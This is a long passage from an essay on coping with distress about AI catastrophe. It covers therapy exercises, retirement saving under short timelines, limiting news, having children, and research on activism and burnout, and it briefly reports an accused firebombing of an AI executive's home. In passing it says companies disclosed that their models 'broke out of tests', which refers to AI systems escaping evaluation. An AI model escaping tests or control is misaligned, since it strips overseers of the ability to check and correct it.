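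The list gives Amira the side she hasn't heard from her eleven pessimists. She should still count its sources as carefully as she counted her friends. Five of the items are works by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru or interviews with her, and several more are by Bender and her co-authors. Many of the items deal with the ideology and money behind the doom story, which may explain why people believe it but can't settle whether it is true. The word "nonexistent" also goes too far, because companies have disclosed that their own models broke out of tests, though people disagree about what those incidents mean. Amira will learn more by reading one good critic and one good pessimist on the same question, such as whether the escape matters.

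### Waiting for 2028

Valentine proposes that if January 2028 feels "basically like" mid-2025, people who focus on doom should stop and seriously reconsider. He compares this to a stop-loss order, which investors leave with a broker to sell if a price falls too far, so that they don't have to decide in a panic. He worries that AI doom resembles a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever while it actually loops. His parents had lived through warnings about unbreathable air and overpopulation, and each new alarm sounded familiar to them.

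Deciding in advance what would change one's mind is good practice, but readers objected to using 2028 as the date. One said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would contradict few of their predictions. Another observed that a delay is evidence about when superintelligence will come, but hardly about how dangerous it will be.

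A delay in the arrival of superintelligence can leave a person's p(doom) almost unchanged. Suppose a man gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving before 2028, a 60% chance of arriving between 2028 and 2050, and a 20% chance of not arriving by then. He thinks it has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives, so his total risk by 2050 is 80% × 25% = 20%. If it hasn't arrived by 2028, he has gained some years, but the chance that it arrives by 2050 is now 60/80, or 75%, and his total risk is 75% × 25%, or about 19%.

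Valentine replied that this missed his point. He wanted to know what people would expect to see if distress, rather than evidence, were driving the focus on doom. Nobody offered a test that could settle the question by 2028. One commenter, however, had changed his mind in both directions, which is some evidence that his estimate follows events. In the mid-2000s he expected superintelligence between about 2035 and 2045. By 2018 he had moved away from that estimate because nothing like ChatGPT existed, and he moved back after later language models appeared.

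December 2026 is already very unlike mid-2025, so Valentine's condition will probably not be met. One reader thought he had the order backwards, and that most people should ease off now and work harder when the end looks near. Valentine agreed, and said he hadn't thought it was realistic to ask for easing off now.

### Weighing the evidence in therapy

CBT therapists have a standard exercise for checking a frightening thought. Suppose a mother of a 14-year-old thinks, "AI will kill my son before he turns 18." She writes the thought down and rates how strongly she believes it, say 90%. She lists the evidence for it, such as the researchers' warnings and the escaped models, and the evidence against it, such as the panel's 1% estimate for a vast catastrophe by 2030. She then writes a thought that fits both lists, perhaps "This could happen, and most experts think it very unlikely by then", and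 rates her belief in the original thought again.

Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that re-examining the evidence often helps with everyday worries. For example, a woman whose friend hasn't texted back may assume the friend no longer likes her, and feel better once she looks at the evidence. He thinks the exercise is "really unhelpful" for people who have already studied existential risk, because they have weighed the evidence and still think the situation is bad.

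He is right about the general question of whether AI is dangerous. But people can think about evidence for years and still miscount it, as Amira did, and asking "How many of these sources are independent?" might help where "Are you sure?" doesn't. The exercise can also show a person that the number she states differs from the belief she acts on. Valentine suspects that most people can't hold a 10% chance of something terrible in mind, and treat it as either nothing or a certainty. If a father says 10% but thinks of his children as already lost, the exercise could help him notice that he doesn't believe his own estimate, even if the estimate doesn't need to change.

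### When checking feeds the fear

A content writer began reading about AI because she feared for her job, and soon came across warnings from Hinton and then Yudkowsky. She wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that she spent every free second looking up the timelines and p(doom) of anyone who sounded credible. She skimmed most of what she found because she couldn't follow the technical arguments. She wrote that it was like getting diagnoses from about thirty different doctors, and that she no longer knew what to believe.

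Clinicians know this pattern from health anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. A doubt makes people anxious, so they check. Checking brings relief, which teaches them to check the next time they have a doubt. The relief fades because no answer can be certain, and they never stay with the doubt long enough to learn that the anxiety would have eased by itself. Greenberg similarly thinks that constantly reading stressful news stops people's brains from becoming "more OK with the thing". Nobody has tested this account on AI risk distress, but it fits what she described.

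Friends who offer comfort can get drawn into the same cycle. The LessWrong post *You will be OK* tried to reassure readers, and some liked the advice but replied that nobody could honestly promise that. A note added to the post said that readers most likely would be OK and should mostly act on that assumption. A commenter accepted this for people's personal lives, but objected that an outcome can be less likely than not and still deserve serious thought. The softer wording is more accurate and also kinder over time, because a promise has to be repeated after every alarming headline.

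Ben could set a date for his next review, perhaps three months away, and write down his estimate, the reasons for it and what would change it. If he wants to check sooner, he can ask himself whether he has learned anything new since he last checked. If he hasn't, he can let the urge pass without checking. If he can't wait, a clinician can guide him through exposure and response prevention, the treatment Ruby recommended, which is designed for this problem.

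Recalibration can also leave someone more frightened. One LessWrong writer had stayed calm for years with the help of reasons why language models would never scale to superintelligence. When progress continued, those reasons stopped convincing them within a few weeks, and they began having nightmares. They feared that each new advance would take away more of their defences. One reply suggested looking for weak points in the arguments for doom, which is sensible for anyone who has read only one side. But a new reason to expect AI progress to stall would reassure the writer only until the next impressive model came out.

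The original belief may have been a reasonable forecast. Suppose the writer had thought a stall was 70% likely, and a catastrophe 30% likely without one. The total risk would have been 30% × 30% = 9%. If later progress cut the chance of a stall to 20%, the total would rise to 80% × 30% = 24%. That ought to worry them more, but it would have been less of a shock if they had accepted the 9% risk from the start instead of treating the stall as certain.

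## Rest, news and life plans under an uncertain future

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% still has to decide how late to work tonight, whether to pay into a pension and whether to have a child. These decisions can themselves be distressing, because people may feel that they are denying the risk if they plan for old age and giving in to despair if they don't.

### When an emergency justifies borrowing from the future

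Various people had told Anna Salamon that they had put parts of their normal lives on hold because AI was an emergency. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), she asks which sacrifices an emergency justifies. People can get more done for a while by skipping sleep and exercise, running up credit card debt or calling in favours, but this leaves them with fewer resources later.

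Salamon thinks whether borrowing is wise depends partly on how long the emergency will last. Someone with five hours to fix a problem may do well to stay up all night, but someone with a year will get more done by sleeping. It also depends on how well the person knows what to do. A woman who will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage knows what she gets for working long hours at a dull job. Someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe rarely knows which project will help, so her health, skills and friendships may prove more useful than whatever she gave them up for.

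In 2022 Salamon wouldn't have been surprised if the most dangerous period was two years away, or more than thirty. Timelines have shortened since, but she said her conclusion rested more on how little anyone knows about creating safety, so it still applies to most people. It applies less to someone with a clear task and a deadline, such as a policy adviser who has a week to amend an AI bill. Salamon accepts that a few people have better plans than most, though she doubts that burning out makes sense even for them. She is surer that burning out on a more or less random machine-learning internship makes no sense.

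Fear can also prompt good changes. Salamon has heard that a brush with death sometimes puts people back in touch with what matters, and she thinks AI risk might do the same. She judges such changes by whether they build up a person's long-term capacities or drain them. Starting to exercise and seeing more of one's friends builds them up, while living on stimulants in a squalid flat with no time to read a book drains them. One reader realised that emergencies had attracted him because they left him no choices to weigh.

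### The case for a normal life

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks catastrophe is very likely if anyone builds human-level AI reasonably soon, but the main claim of his *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) is that "Normal Life is Worth Living". He argues that a normal future might still happen, and that people who aren't ready for one will feel the strain well before it arrives. People who have made it hard to return to a normal life also find it harder to admit that they were wrong. He thinks living as if there were no tomorrow can be fun for a month but not for years, and that even the shortest timelines he had seen were long enough for people to suffer the consequences.

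People often ask pessimists why they don't borrow heavily and never repay. Someone with a loan due in 2033 gains little if she has to start saving to repay it, and if she doesn't plan to repay, she will be in trouble if she and the bank both survive. Mowshowitz makes an exception for mortgages, which let people borrow cheaply for a long time.

His advice to learn to code has held up least well. He reasoned that if AI wiped out the demand for coding, people would have bigger problems than losing that work. But AI could take over much of a junior programmer's job years before it endangered her life, leaving her with an ordinary money problem. More broadly, he advised people to stay healthy and flexible, and not to leave their jobs for manual trades yet, because earlier predictions about which jobs would disappear had been wrong. By the same reasoning, a student who fears that her degree will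 never pay off should usually finish it, unless she has a specific better use for the time.

A later reviewer in the LessWrong discussion of the essay, apparently Mowshowitz himself, no longer endorses quite everything in it, but says that its core messages still seem true and that it needs updating for 2025. The essay had suggested that AI might stall for lack of training data, or that regulation might keep life fairly normal. A reader who agreed that it needs updating now found both much less likely. That weakens one of Mowshowitz's reasons, but being unprepared for a normal future is stressful even if that future is fairly unlikely. Another reader returns to the essay whenever AI frightens them, to "avoid making foolish life decisions".

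### Workers who don't pay into a pension

The essay *No one in my org puts money in their pension* describes a London party in 2022 where an alignment researcher said that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension, because they all doubted they would need it. The essayist spent the next few weeks wondering whether to save less too. Several readers replied that they did pay into pensions. Another wrote that they regretted every contribution they had made, after Google released an impressive new model in early 2024. The evidence is a second-hand account of one workplace and a handful of comments, so it can't show how common the practice is.

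Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, is a more prominent example. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. He may yet be right, but he has already gone ten years without adding to his 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, and those contributions could have been growing. Anyone who copies him would risk the same loss if humanity lasts longer than he expects. Mowshowitz tells a similar story about the nuclear strategists at RAND, who "famously" didn't save for retirement because they didn't expect to live that long. A reader searched for a source for this story and couldn't find one.

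Jeff Kaufman, who is building an early-warning system for engineered pandemics, argued in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) that even people who expect enormous change are likely enough to need the money that they should plan for it. He added that American retirement accounts are less restrictive than they sound, since savers can withdraw money early in several ways. In *Personal AI Planning*, he expected serious changes within two to five years, but was still saving, booking dance gigs a year ahead and raising his children for "the world of the recent past".

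By 2026 Kaufman thought his family should stop contributing. In *Donating 80% while it still counts*, he explains that he and his wife gave away 81% in 2025, partly from savings, because they think money can do the most good before very powerful AI arrives. He puts the chance that the world will have changed substantially by 2028 at about 55%, and the chance that he and his readers won't be there to discuss it at about 10%. He can afford to be wrong, because if the couple paid off their house, they would still have about $1 million and an income, including rent from lodgers, of about $100,000 a year before tax. A reader with much smaller savings said the post made them slightly anxious. Kaufman says people shouldn't give so much that they would be destitute if the world stayed normal.

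Some optimists also think saving is pointless. Elon Musk predicted that within a decade or two AI will create such abundance that nobody will need to save for retirement. Schrager (2026), an AI optimist herself, replies in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* that AI can't suspend the basic laws of economics. In November, Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong users *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, and both people who replied were against stopping. One pointed out that someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, because in that case their whole life is ahead of them.

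### How much should doubt reduce saving?

Suppose a woman divides one unit of money between now and later. She values the money in each period by its logarithm, so doubling it is always worth the same to her, and a pound matters more when she has few. Let $x$ be the share she saves and $s$ the probability that the later period will matter, meaning that she is alive and money still makes a difference to her. She wants to make this as large as possible:

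$$\ln(1-x) + s\,\ln x$$

At the best split, moving another penny from now to later gains exactly as much as it loses:

$$\frac{1}{1-x}=\frac{s}{x} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x=\frac{s}{1+s}$$

*How much money should we be saving for retirement?* offers a simpler rule of thumb, multiplying normal saving by the probability that transformative AI won't have arrived by retirement. The table compares the two, with that probability as $s$.

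| Chance that later matters | Best share to save | As a percentage of normal saving | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 44% | 89% | 80% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| 20% | 17% | 33% | 20% |
| 10% | 9% | 18% | 10% |

A person who thinks there is only a 50% chance that her old age will matter should therefore still save two-thirds of the normal amount, because if it does matter, she will badly need the first few pounds. The rule of thumb is less cautious, and its author concedes that people who want to be equally sure of not running out of money might need to save somewhat more.

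In the model, the best share to save is never zero, partly because the logarithm makes having no money at all infinitely bad. Most people would have some money even if they saved nothing. If a state pension will provide 0.2 units however much she saves, the best share falls to $(s-0.2)/(1+s)$, which is 40% when $s$ is 1, 20% when $s$ is 0.5, and zero when $s$ is 0.2 or lower. Someone with a generous guaranteed pension and a very high p(doom) could therefore reasonably stop saving.

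The model also treats the two periods as equally long and savings as useless until the second. But savings can pay for a year out of work or a move to a lower-paid job in AI safety, and people who opt out of a pension may lose their employer's contributions as well. Money could also still matter after superintelligence arrives. If AI took most jobs but people still had to pay rent, savings would matter more than they do now, so $s$ has to include those futures too.

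### Limiting the news

Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that he subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day. He reasons that if something isn't important enough to be the top story, it probably isn't important enough for him to care about. People who need to follow AI for work can choose a few trusted sources and ignore the rest. He thinks a reliable system lets them stop watching because they no longer fear missing something critical.

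To show how checking keeps a fear going, he describes a friend who flies regularly but is still terrified. The friend checks the weather constantly and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he learns only that flying is safe for people who check. Rodriguez anticipated the objection that flying really is safe and AI may not be, and answered that following every development doesn't make anyone safer. That is true of nearly everyone, though a campaigner may need to hear about a vote the same day. Other people can usefully ask whether the news would change what they do this week.

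Tangle's *Raised By a Doomer* (2026) begins in a London park, where the writer puts away a phone and tries to ease a tight throat. Six months of warnings about AI on social media had left the writer anxious, but the anxiety seemed worth accepting to stay informed about a matter of life and death. If Greenberg is right that nearly all alarming articles are reminders of what readers already know, though, the scrolling added little information, and half an hour with a good weekly summary would provide most of it with much less fear.

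Researchers have tested cutting back on social media in controlled trials, though not specifically for AI risk distress. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Compared with people who kept their accounts, they gained about an hour a day and their well-being was 0.09 standard deviations higher. This is a small effect that would put the average person who deactivated above about 54% of those who didn't. Their knowledge of the news was also 0.19 standard deviations lower. A much larger experiment before the 2020 election found even smaller emotional benefits, about 0.06 standard deviations for leaving Facebook and 0.04 for leaving Instagram.

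Limiting social media use may be more realistic than quitting. In *No More FOMO* (2018), Melissa Hunt and colleagues asked some of 143 students to spend no more than ten minutes a day on each of three platforms. After three weeks, those students were less lonely and depressed than the students who had carried on as usual. Anxiety fell in both groups, so that drop can't be attributed to the limit. People whose feeds are full of extinction warnings might benefit more than these students did, or they might keep worrying even when they are off their phones.

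### Rest that restores

Greenberg observes that people often open social media to unwind and end up more on edge than before. He recommends replacing it with what he calls "glad you did it" activities, which meet the same need but don't feel like a waste of time afterwards. If a researcher scrolls because she is tired, she could walk the dog or ring a friend. Many people replace the scrolling with work, which doesn't meet the need for rest, so they are soon scrolling again. His evidence is modest, as it comes from early readers of his self-improvement book who kept telling him that the idea had helped them.

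Rest can feel unjustified when the stakes are so high. One person in Greenberg's survey wrote that because the need is unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". Greenberg compares such people to Olympic athletes, who care enormously about winning but still take days off because training at full intensity every day would injure them. This comparison justifies as much rest as good work requires, but not necessarily more. He also argues that people value friendship and pleasure for their own sake, and that the pull of a value grows stronger the longer they neglect it. On that view, a researcher doesn't have to prove that dinner with her sister will make her more productive.

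Greenberg's respondents also advised newcomers to act on early signs of trouble, such as poor sleep or waking up stressed every day, and to keep friends outside the field. Greenberg, who lives in New York, has been shocked on visits to the San Francisco Bay Area that people couldn't hold a single conversation about anything but AI, even at parties.

### Whether to have a child

Mowshowitz supports having children despite AI risk. He thinks they make the world and their parents' lives better even if the world then ends, and says he would much rather exist for a while than never exist. He would reconsider only for a very small number of people who are uniquely placed to reduce the risk. Salamon also opposes putting romantic and reproductive goals on hold. She suspects that people who set aside their deepest personal wishes damage their ability to care about anything, though she admits that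 this is probably the hardest of her opinions to justify.

Several readers of Mowshowitz's essay disagreed. One said they would love to have healthy children but won't, because the children would probably die early. Another feared creating someone who might suffer unimaginably. Others replied that the most extreme suffering scenarios mostly don't involve people alive today, but nobody settled how likely those scenarios are. A third reader, whose partner was older, said they had become less likely to have biological children and more likely to adopt.

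Much of the disagreement is about whether a short, happy life is good for the person who lives it. If it is, a couple who think their child would have an 80% chance of growing up have little reason to avoid having the child for the child's sake, because even a child who died young would have had some good years. Mowshowitz's own preference for existing doesn't prove that such a life is good for the child, since a child who is never born misses nothing. The fear of extreme suffering is harder to answer. A few happy years can't outweigh that suffering for a couple who think it reasonably likely, so their decision depends on its probability.

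Mowshowitz also says that children give their parents hope and something to protect, but Ruby and Duleba found that children can give parents more to fear too. Having a child mainly to feel better about the future is a large gamble with the child's life.

Waiting to have a child is another option, but it is riskier for some people than for others. A couple aged 28 could wait three years, see how AI develops and probably still have a child. A woman of 39 who waits that long may lose the chance, and she may be no more certain about AI at 42. If she would want a child in a world without AI risk, and thinks her child would probably live to adulthood, waiting for certainty is likely to mean she never has one.

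People who work on AI risk may feel they should give it all their time. Rodriguez chose to become a mother, and says she had to grieve for the part of herself that wanted to work 80-hour weeks. She listened to that part's objections before deciding against them, and found this better than pretending she was giving nothing up. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* says having children is probably good despite the risk, though the writer wants to think more about it before having any.

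Parents then have to decide what to tell their children. Mowshowitz wouldn't hide the risk from his, but thinks telling them that they may not grow up would only distress them. In the LessWrong discussion, one parent's four-year-old learned how the dinosaurs died and started checking the window for asteroids, apparently without much alarm. The child's eight-year-old sibling asked whether humans would go extinct in their lifetime. Their father said definitely not, because humans couldn't be extinct while the child was alive, but the child said this didn't make them feel better.

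## Activism and career change as ways of coping

Some people who fear AI try to do something about it, and many of them recommend this as a way to ease the fear. A long-time volunteer with PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, tells every newcomer that "action is the antidote to anxiety". The reason given is that acting lets people influence the problem instead of just being subject to it.

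For about a year from March 2023, the volunteer gave money to AI risk organisations and campaigned online, and grew steadily more anxious. One evening they sobbed in the shower because they felt they weren't doing enough. They then founded a local group alone in Phoenix, Arizona, and began by handing out flyers. They expected people to mock them, but almost everyone was nice, and the volunteer had fun. After one meeting with them, a state representative drafted a bill on AI transparency. They still think everyone will probably die soon, but say they now get anxious only about things like preparing presentations.

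The volunteer's experience is more complicated than the slogan suggests. They were already taking action during the year in which their anxiety grew, so not every kind of action helped. They have also done a lot of emotional "processing" since then, which may explain some of the improvement. They are still distressed, and describe themselves as "anxious when I take action and depressed when I don't".

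### Four ways action might help

Action might help people by giving them a sense of control. A woman who lies awake worrying about AI can't stop its development, but she can decide to call her representative on Monday. If the sense of control is what helps, she could act alone and still feel better, but she would probably feel worse whenever her efforts failed, and one meeting rarely gets a bill drafted.

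Activism might also give distressed people company. According to *Climate distress and social identity*, people with climate distress are commonly advised to act collectively, partly so that a group can support them. If company is what helps, people could feel calmer after joining a campaign that achieves nothing, or a group unrelated to AI, such as a choir.

Action might also give people meaning. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that feeling able to do something worthwhile is a critical part of hope. Rodriguez, his interviewer, recalled a "high" when she first came to believe in existential risks, because she felt she had learned something important that few others took seriously. But she also traced some of her guilt to the belief that she might be one of the few people who could make a difference. Greenberg likes to feel special too, but he compared the danger of wanting this to three people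 knocking each other over to be the one who saves a drowning child.

Finally, action might help just by distracting people from reading about doom. Greenberg compares starting work on a problem to behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which people resume activities they used to value. They predict how much they will enjoy each activity, do it, and then rate how much they enjoyed it, which is usually more than they predicted. They don't have to decide whether life has meaning first. But the activities can be anything the person values, so the comparison supports going to a football match as much as going to a protest.

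### What people in the field reported in 2026

Greenberg's survey covered people who worked on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and building the effective altruism community. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. Rodriguez puts the sample at about 80, and the number of answers per question ranged from about 60 to 110.

The median respondent ticked six items on a list of psychological difficulties. Trouble switching off after work was the most common, at 68%, followed by imposter syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Fewer reported loneliness (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%), relationship difficulties (28%) or fear of death (22%). About half (52%) said such difficulties hurt their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The typical respondent was strained but still functioning,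 since very few seemed to have an anxiety or depressive disorder.

Some respondents said their anxiety fell once they began working on the problem. Rodriguez summarizes them as finding agency more bearable than passive dread. A couple of them complained that a question about how hard the work had been on their mental health offered no answer for people whose mental health had improved. Greenberg's team therefore has percentages for the harms but only scattered comments about the benefits.

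The survey can't show how AI safety workers are doing, because its percentages also include people whose distress may come from other sources, such as footage of factory farms. People with psychological difficulties may also have been more willing to answer, while those who had already burned out and left were probably harder to reach. Even a random sample of 80 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points on the 68%. Nobody assessed the respondents' mental health before they started the work, so the survey can't show whether the work improved or worsened it.

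Therapists who treat people in the field told Rodriguez that chronic stress often turns into burnout, sometimes through cycles of sprinting and crashing. One respondent described swinging between frantic, anxious work and procrastination while "deeply burnt out". People who took up the work to quiet their fear are at particular risk, because they may come to rely on that fear to make themselves work. Greenberg borrows the term "dirty fuel" for such motives, which can produce results for years but do serious psychological harm. He suggests first trying other motives, such as curiosity or working with a friend, on small tasks, since people are understandably scared to give up the only method that has worked for them.

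### Is it the subject or the job?

When a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum presented these figures as a serious problem for AI safety, one commenter doubted that thinking about extinction was the main cause. The commenter said it was flattering to believe that people suffer because their work is so important, when long hours, poor boundaries and competition for status could explain much of the distress. As evidence, the commenter cited figures for early-career academics, which they had found using an AI model.

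| Difficulty | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% had trouble | 78% ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% had anxiety or worry | 39.3% had symptoms of an anxiety disorder (17% in another study) |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 26.5% had symptoms of a depressive disorder (24% in another study) |
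| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely or very severely lonely, during the Covid pandemic |
| Leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health |

The columns mostly measure different things, though they look similar. It takes much less distress to tick "anxiety or worry" on a list than to have symptoms of a disorder. Greenberg found few disorders, so the academics may be worse off.

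Another reader replied that young academics are notoriously unhappy because of low pay, too many PhDs and no job security. AI safety is comparatively well funded, so if its workers are just as unhappy, the subject itself must be contributing to their unhappiness.

The commenter answered that much of the field isn't secure. Self-described AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time workers according to a 2025 estimate, which is probably too low. Yet people who run training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, plus about 300 others, and many of these last only a few months. Among 647 people who had completed one of nine relatively advanced fellowships, 21.5% had done another at some point, and 11.1% did another afterwards. MATS, a prominent research fellowship, tracked 18 participants who had finished an extension of the programme. Five months later,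 six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed.

I think the commenter made the stronger case about job security, but that doesn't show that insecurity causes the distress. Comparing people in the same field who have permanent jobs with those on short fellowships would help test this, but nobody seems to have done it. The two causes may also make each other worse. A senior manager in the field suspects that even people who don't work the longest hours burn out, because the stakes make it hard to justify stopping. A participant in one summer residency burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional career. Workload alone didn't seem to explain it, since people there also talked about AI at lunch, at home and at parties.

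The cause of distress among people who work on AI risk matters to anyone thinking of joining the field to feel less afraid. If insecure work causes much of the distress, a newcomer could reduce the harm by waiting for a longer contract or a better manager, without changing her mind about AI. If the subject itself causes most of it, she would still think about extinction all day, even in a permanent job.

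### What studies of climate activists have found

Researchers have studied climate activists far more than AI campaigners. The two groups are not fully comparable, partly because people worried about the climate can also recycle or fly less, while people worried about AI have no obvious equivalent.

In late 2020, Schwartz, Benoit and colleagues (2022), in *Climate change anxiety and mental health*, surveyed 284 American students aged 18 to 35. They asked about individual action, such as recycling, and collective action, such as joining protests or organising petitions. Among students who did little collective action, each extra point on a five-point scale of climate-related rumination, lost sleep and similar problems was associated with 3.3 more points on a 24-point depression scale. Among those who did a lot, the increase was 0.9 points, which could have been due to chance. The association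 did not differ in this way with individual action. The researchers concluded that collective action may make depression less likely to accompany climate anxiety.

This is weak evidence that activism helps, though people often cite it. The researchers tested eight combinations of anxiety, action and symptoms, and only this one was statistically significant. If the tests were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result would be about one in three. The buffering also applied only to depression, while the slogan is about anxiety. Overall, activists had no fewer symptoms of depression or general anxiety than other students, and they had more climate anxiety. Individual action, though, was associated with slightly fewer symptoms of general anxiety.

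Later studies are no more encouraging about collective action. *The relationships among nature connectedness, climate anxiety, climate action, climate knowledge* reports that individual action was associated with less psychological distress and collective action with more, as an earlier study had found. In *Climate Change Worry in Italian Young Adults*, the more committed activists felt more capable of making a difference but worried more and had poorer mental health, which counts against the idea that a sense of control is enough to relieve distress. Commons Library's research summary, *Health and Climate Activism*, lists burnout, despair and guilt among the harms that several studies have found.

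Burnout seems to be common among activists in general. *Activist Burnout Among Climate Justice Activists in Austria* cites an estimate that 50% to 60% of activists burn out, meaning that accumulated stress makes them scale back or stop, at least for a time. It also cites a study in which 60% of student activists said that activism had harmed their well-being. Sometimes the organisation is at fault. In Commons Library's *The Impact of Climate Activism on Health*, a climate activist recalls being asked to help push out a colleague who left on time and took full lunch breaks, and later having a breakdown at the same organisation.

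The most useful study, *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action* (Thompson, Curtin and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 151 British environmental activists and volunteers and 90 other young people at the start, after six months and after twelve months. The results below compare the activists and volunteers with the others, after adjusting for each person's answers to the first survey.

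| | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Higher by 5.6 points | Higher by 2.2 points |
| General psychological distress | Lower by 3.7 points | No clear difference |
| Distress about climate change | Higher by 5.4 points | No clear difference |
| Interference of climate worries with daily life | No clear difference | Lower by 5.5 points |

At six months, the activists and volunteers felt better in general but worse about the climate. By a year, climate worries were interfering less with their sleep, work and relationships, though it isn't clear that the worries themselves had eased. If AI campaigning works similarly, feeling more frightened after a few months wouldn't mean that a newcomer is doing it wrong, but the fear may not go away.

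Thompson and colleagues also tested why action might help. Feeling more connected to other people accounted for only about 13% of the difference in well-being. People who felt more connected also reported more climate distress, perhaps because activists' friends talk about the climate. Social connection may therefore improve well-being without reducing distress.

These results warrant caution because only 53% of the participants completed the last survey. The activists were also already involved when the study began, so it can't show how starting activism affects people. Well-being rose by 5.6 points, a fifth of the scale's range, which is surprisingly large for people who were mostly carrying on as before. The six-month survey took place during the hottest year on record, when some British activists were facing long prison sentences, which may explain some of the extra distress.

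### Why the direction of cause is unclear

If activists are more anxious than other people, activism may have made them anxious by exposing them to more bad news, but anxious people may also be more likely to become activists. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action* found that Britons with more climate anxiety were more likely to take part in activism. It interprets the anxiety as a motive, but the same correlation would appear if activism had caused the anxiety.

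If activists are less depressed, activism may have lifted their mood, or depression may have kept other people from taking part. Some of the most distressed students in Schwartz's study wanted to do more but seemed paralysed. One wished there were a group to join, but the pandemic had made it hard to meet people.

Activism can also seem to reduce anxiety because the most anxious members leave. Suppose ten people join a campaign, five with an anxiety score of 5 and five with a score of 15, so the average is 10. Nobody's anxiety changes, but three of the people who scored 15 burn out and quit. The average among the remaining seven is now (5 × 5 + 2 × 15) / 7, or about 7.9. Someone who met only those seven might credit activism for their lower average anxiety.

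A trial could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning frightened people who want to campaign to start either now or in three months. I don't know of any such trial for AI risk. A newcomer can try a rough version by choosing a small task, recording her sleep and mood for a few weeks before and after starting it, and stopping if she gets worse.

### People who apply and are rejected

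Suppose an accountant is frightened by AI and feels better the day he decides to retrain as a safety researcher. He applies to ten fellowships that each accept 5% of applicants, which is similar to the recent rate at MATS (4% to 7%, down from about 15% around 2024). If the decisions were independent, he would have a 60% chance of being rejected by all ten. But programmes look for similar people, so a weaker applicant is more likely than that to be rejected everywhere.

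Rejection from AI safety programs or jobs can take away everything that made an applicant feel better. They no longer feel in control, they haven't met the colleagues they hoped for, and if they have come to see the work as the point of their life, a form email may feel like a judgment of their worth. But rejection is not a reliable measure of an applicant. A co-director of MATS has said that many of the people it rejects are proficient researchers, and employers in the field often want senior people who need little supervision.

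An accountant who wants to work on AI risk would do better to start with something that needs nobody's permission, such as joining a local campaign or writing to their representative. This follows Sabien's advice not to let other people decide whether you have succeeded. They would also do better to keep their job while applying for roles in the field, and could ask whether it needs accountants. An older applicant with a family and ten years of experience has more to lose, and should probably find out whether a suitable role exists before resigning or moving city.

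### People far from any hub

Much of the paid work on AI safety is in a few places, especially the San Francisco Bay Area. One forum commenter found it "a bit crazymaking" even to think about AI safety elsewhere, with so little understanding from people nearby. The commenter suggested that people without a job in the field start a local group if possible, or otherwise set a reminder to call their senators every month or two, delete Twitter and try not to think about AI too much.

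This modest form of action may suit many people better than moving. It gives them a definite task that they can finish, but it doesn't give them company. The volunteer in Phoenix shows that someone can build a group from nothing, but handing flyers to strangers despite social anxiety takes unusual determination. A person who tries to start a group and attracts no one may feel lonelier than before.

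Friends and relatives who don't share the fear can still offer company. Greenberg advises against trying to persuade them. A man could tell his sister, "I have to think about AI all day and I find it disturbing", which she can sympathise with even if she thinks AI is harmless. If he insists that she accept his p(doom) first, they will probably argue about that instead. Rodriguez doubted that all her friends and relatives could sympathise, so this won't always work.

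### When action turns to despair or violence

Therapists told Rodriguez that some of their clients became hopeless, and even nihilistic, after working on the risks and finding them harder to reduce than they had expected. Schwartz and colleagues cite research suggesting that activism can increase despair when it fails to reach its goals. This is a serious weakness in the idea that "action is the antidote", because a campaign to halt AI may well fail, and a volunteer who depends on progress to stay calm will become more distressed as the news gets worse.

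The Phoenix volunteer tells people in an acute crisis, or whose activism has become unsustainable, to make getting well their first priority, and reminds them that others will carry on while they recover. Organisers can help such people by giving them permission to stop rather than another task.

Some people fear that desperate activists will turn violent. A Texas man is accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 10 April 2026. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, relays a San Francisco Chronicle report that police were trying to identify a woman who may have helped him. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that more details about his mental health emerged at a court appearance on 8 July, where the judge scheduled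 a preliminary hearing. The accusation doesn't establish his guilt or motive, and one case can't show that activism makes people dangerous.

Using action mainly for relief is still risky, because the act that brings the most relief may not be the one that helps most. A frightened person may find writing to a politician unsatisfying and want to do something dramatic. If they notice that they are choosing a plan because they can't bear to do nothing, they should put it through Leahy's check before acting. Anyone thinking of harming themselves or others needs urgent help.

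### Stepping back from the front lines

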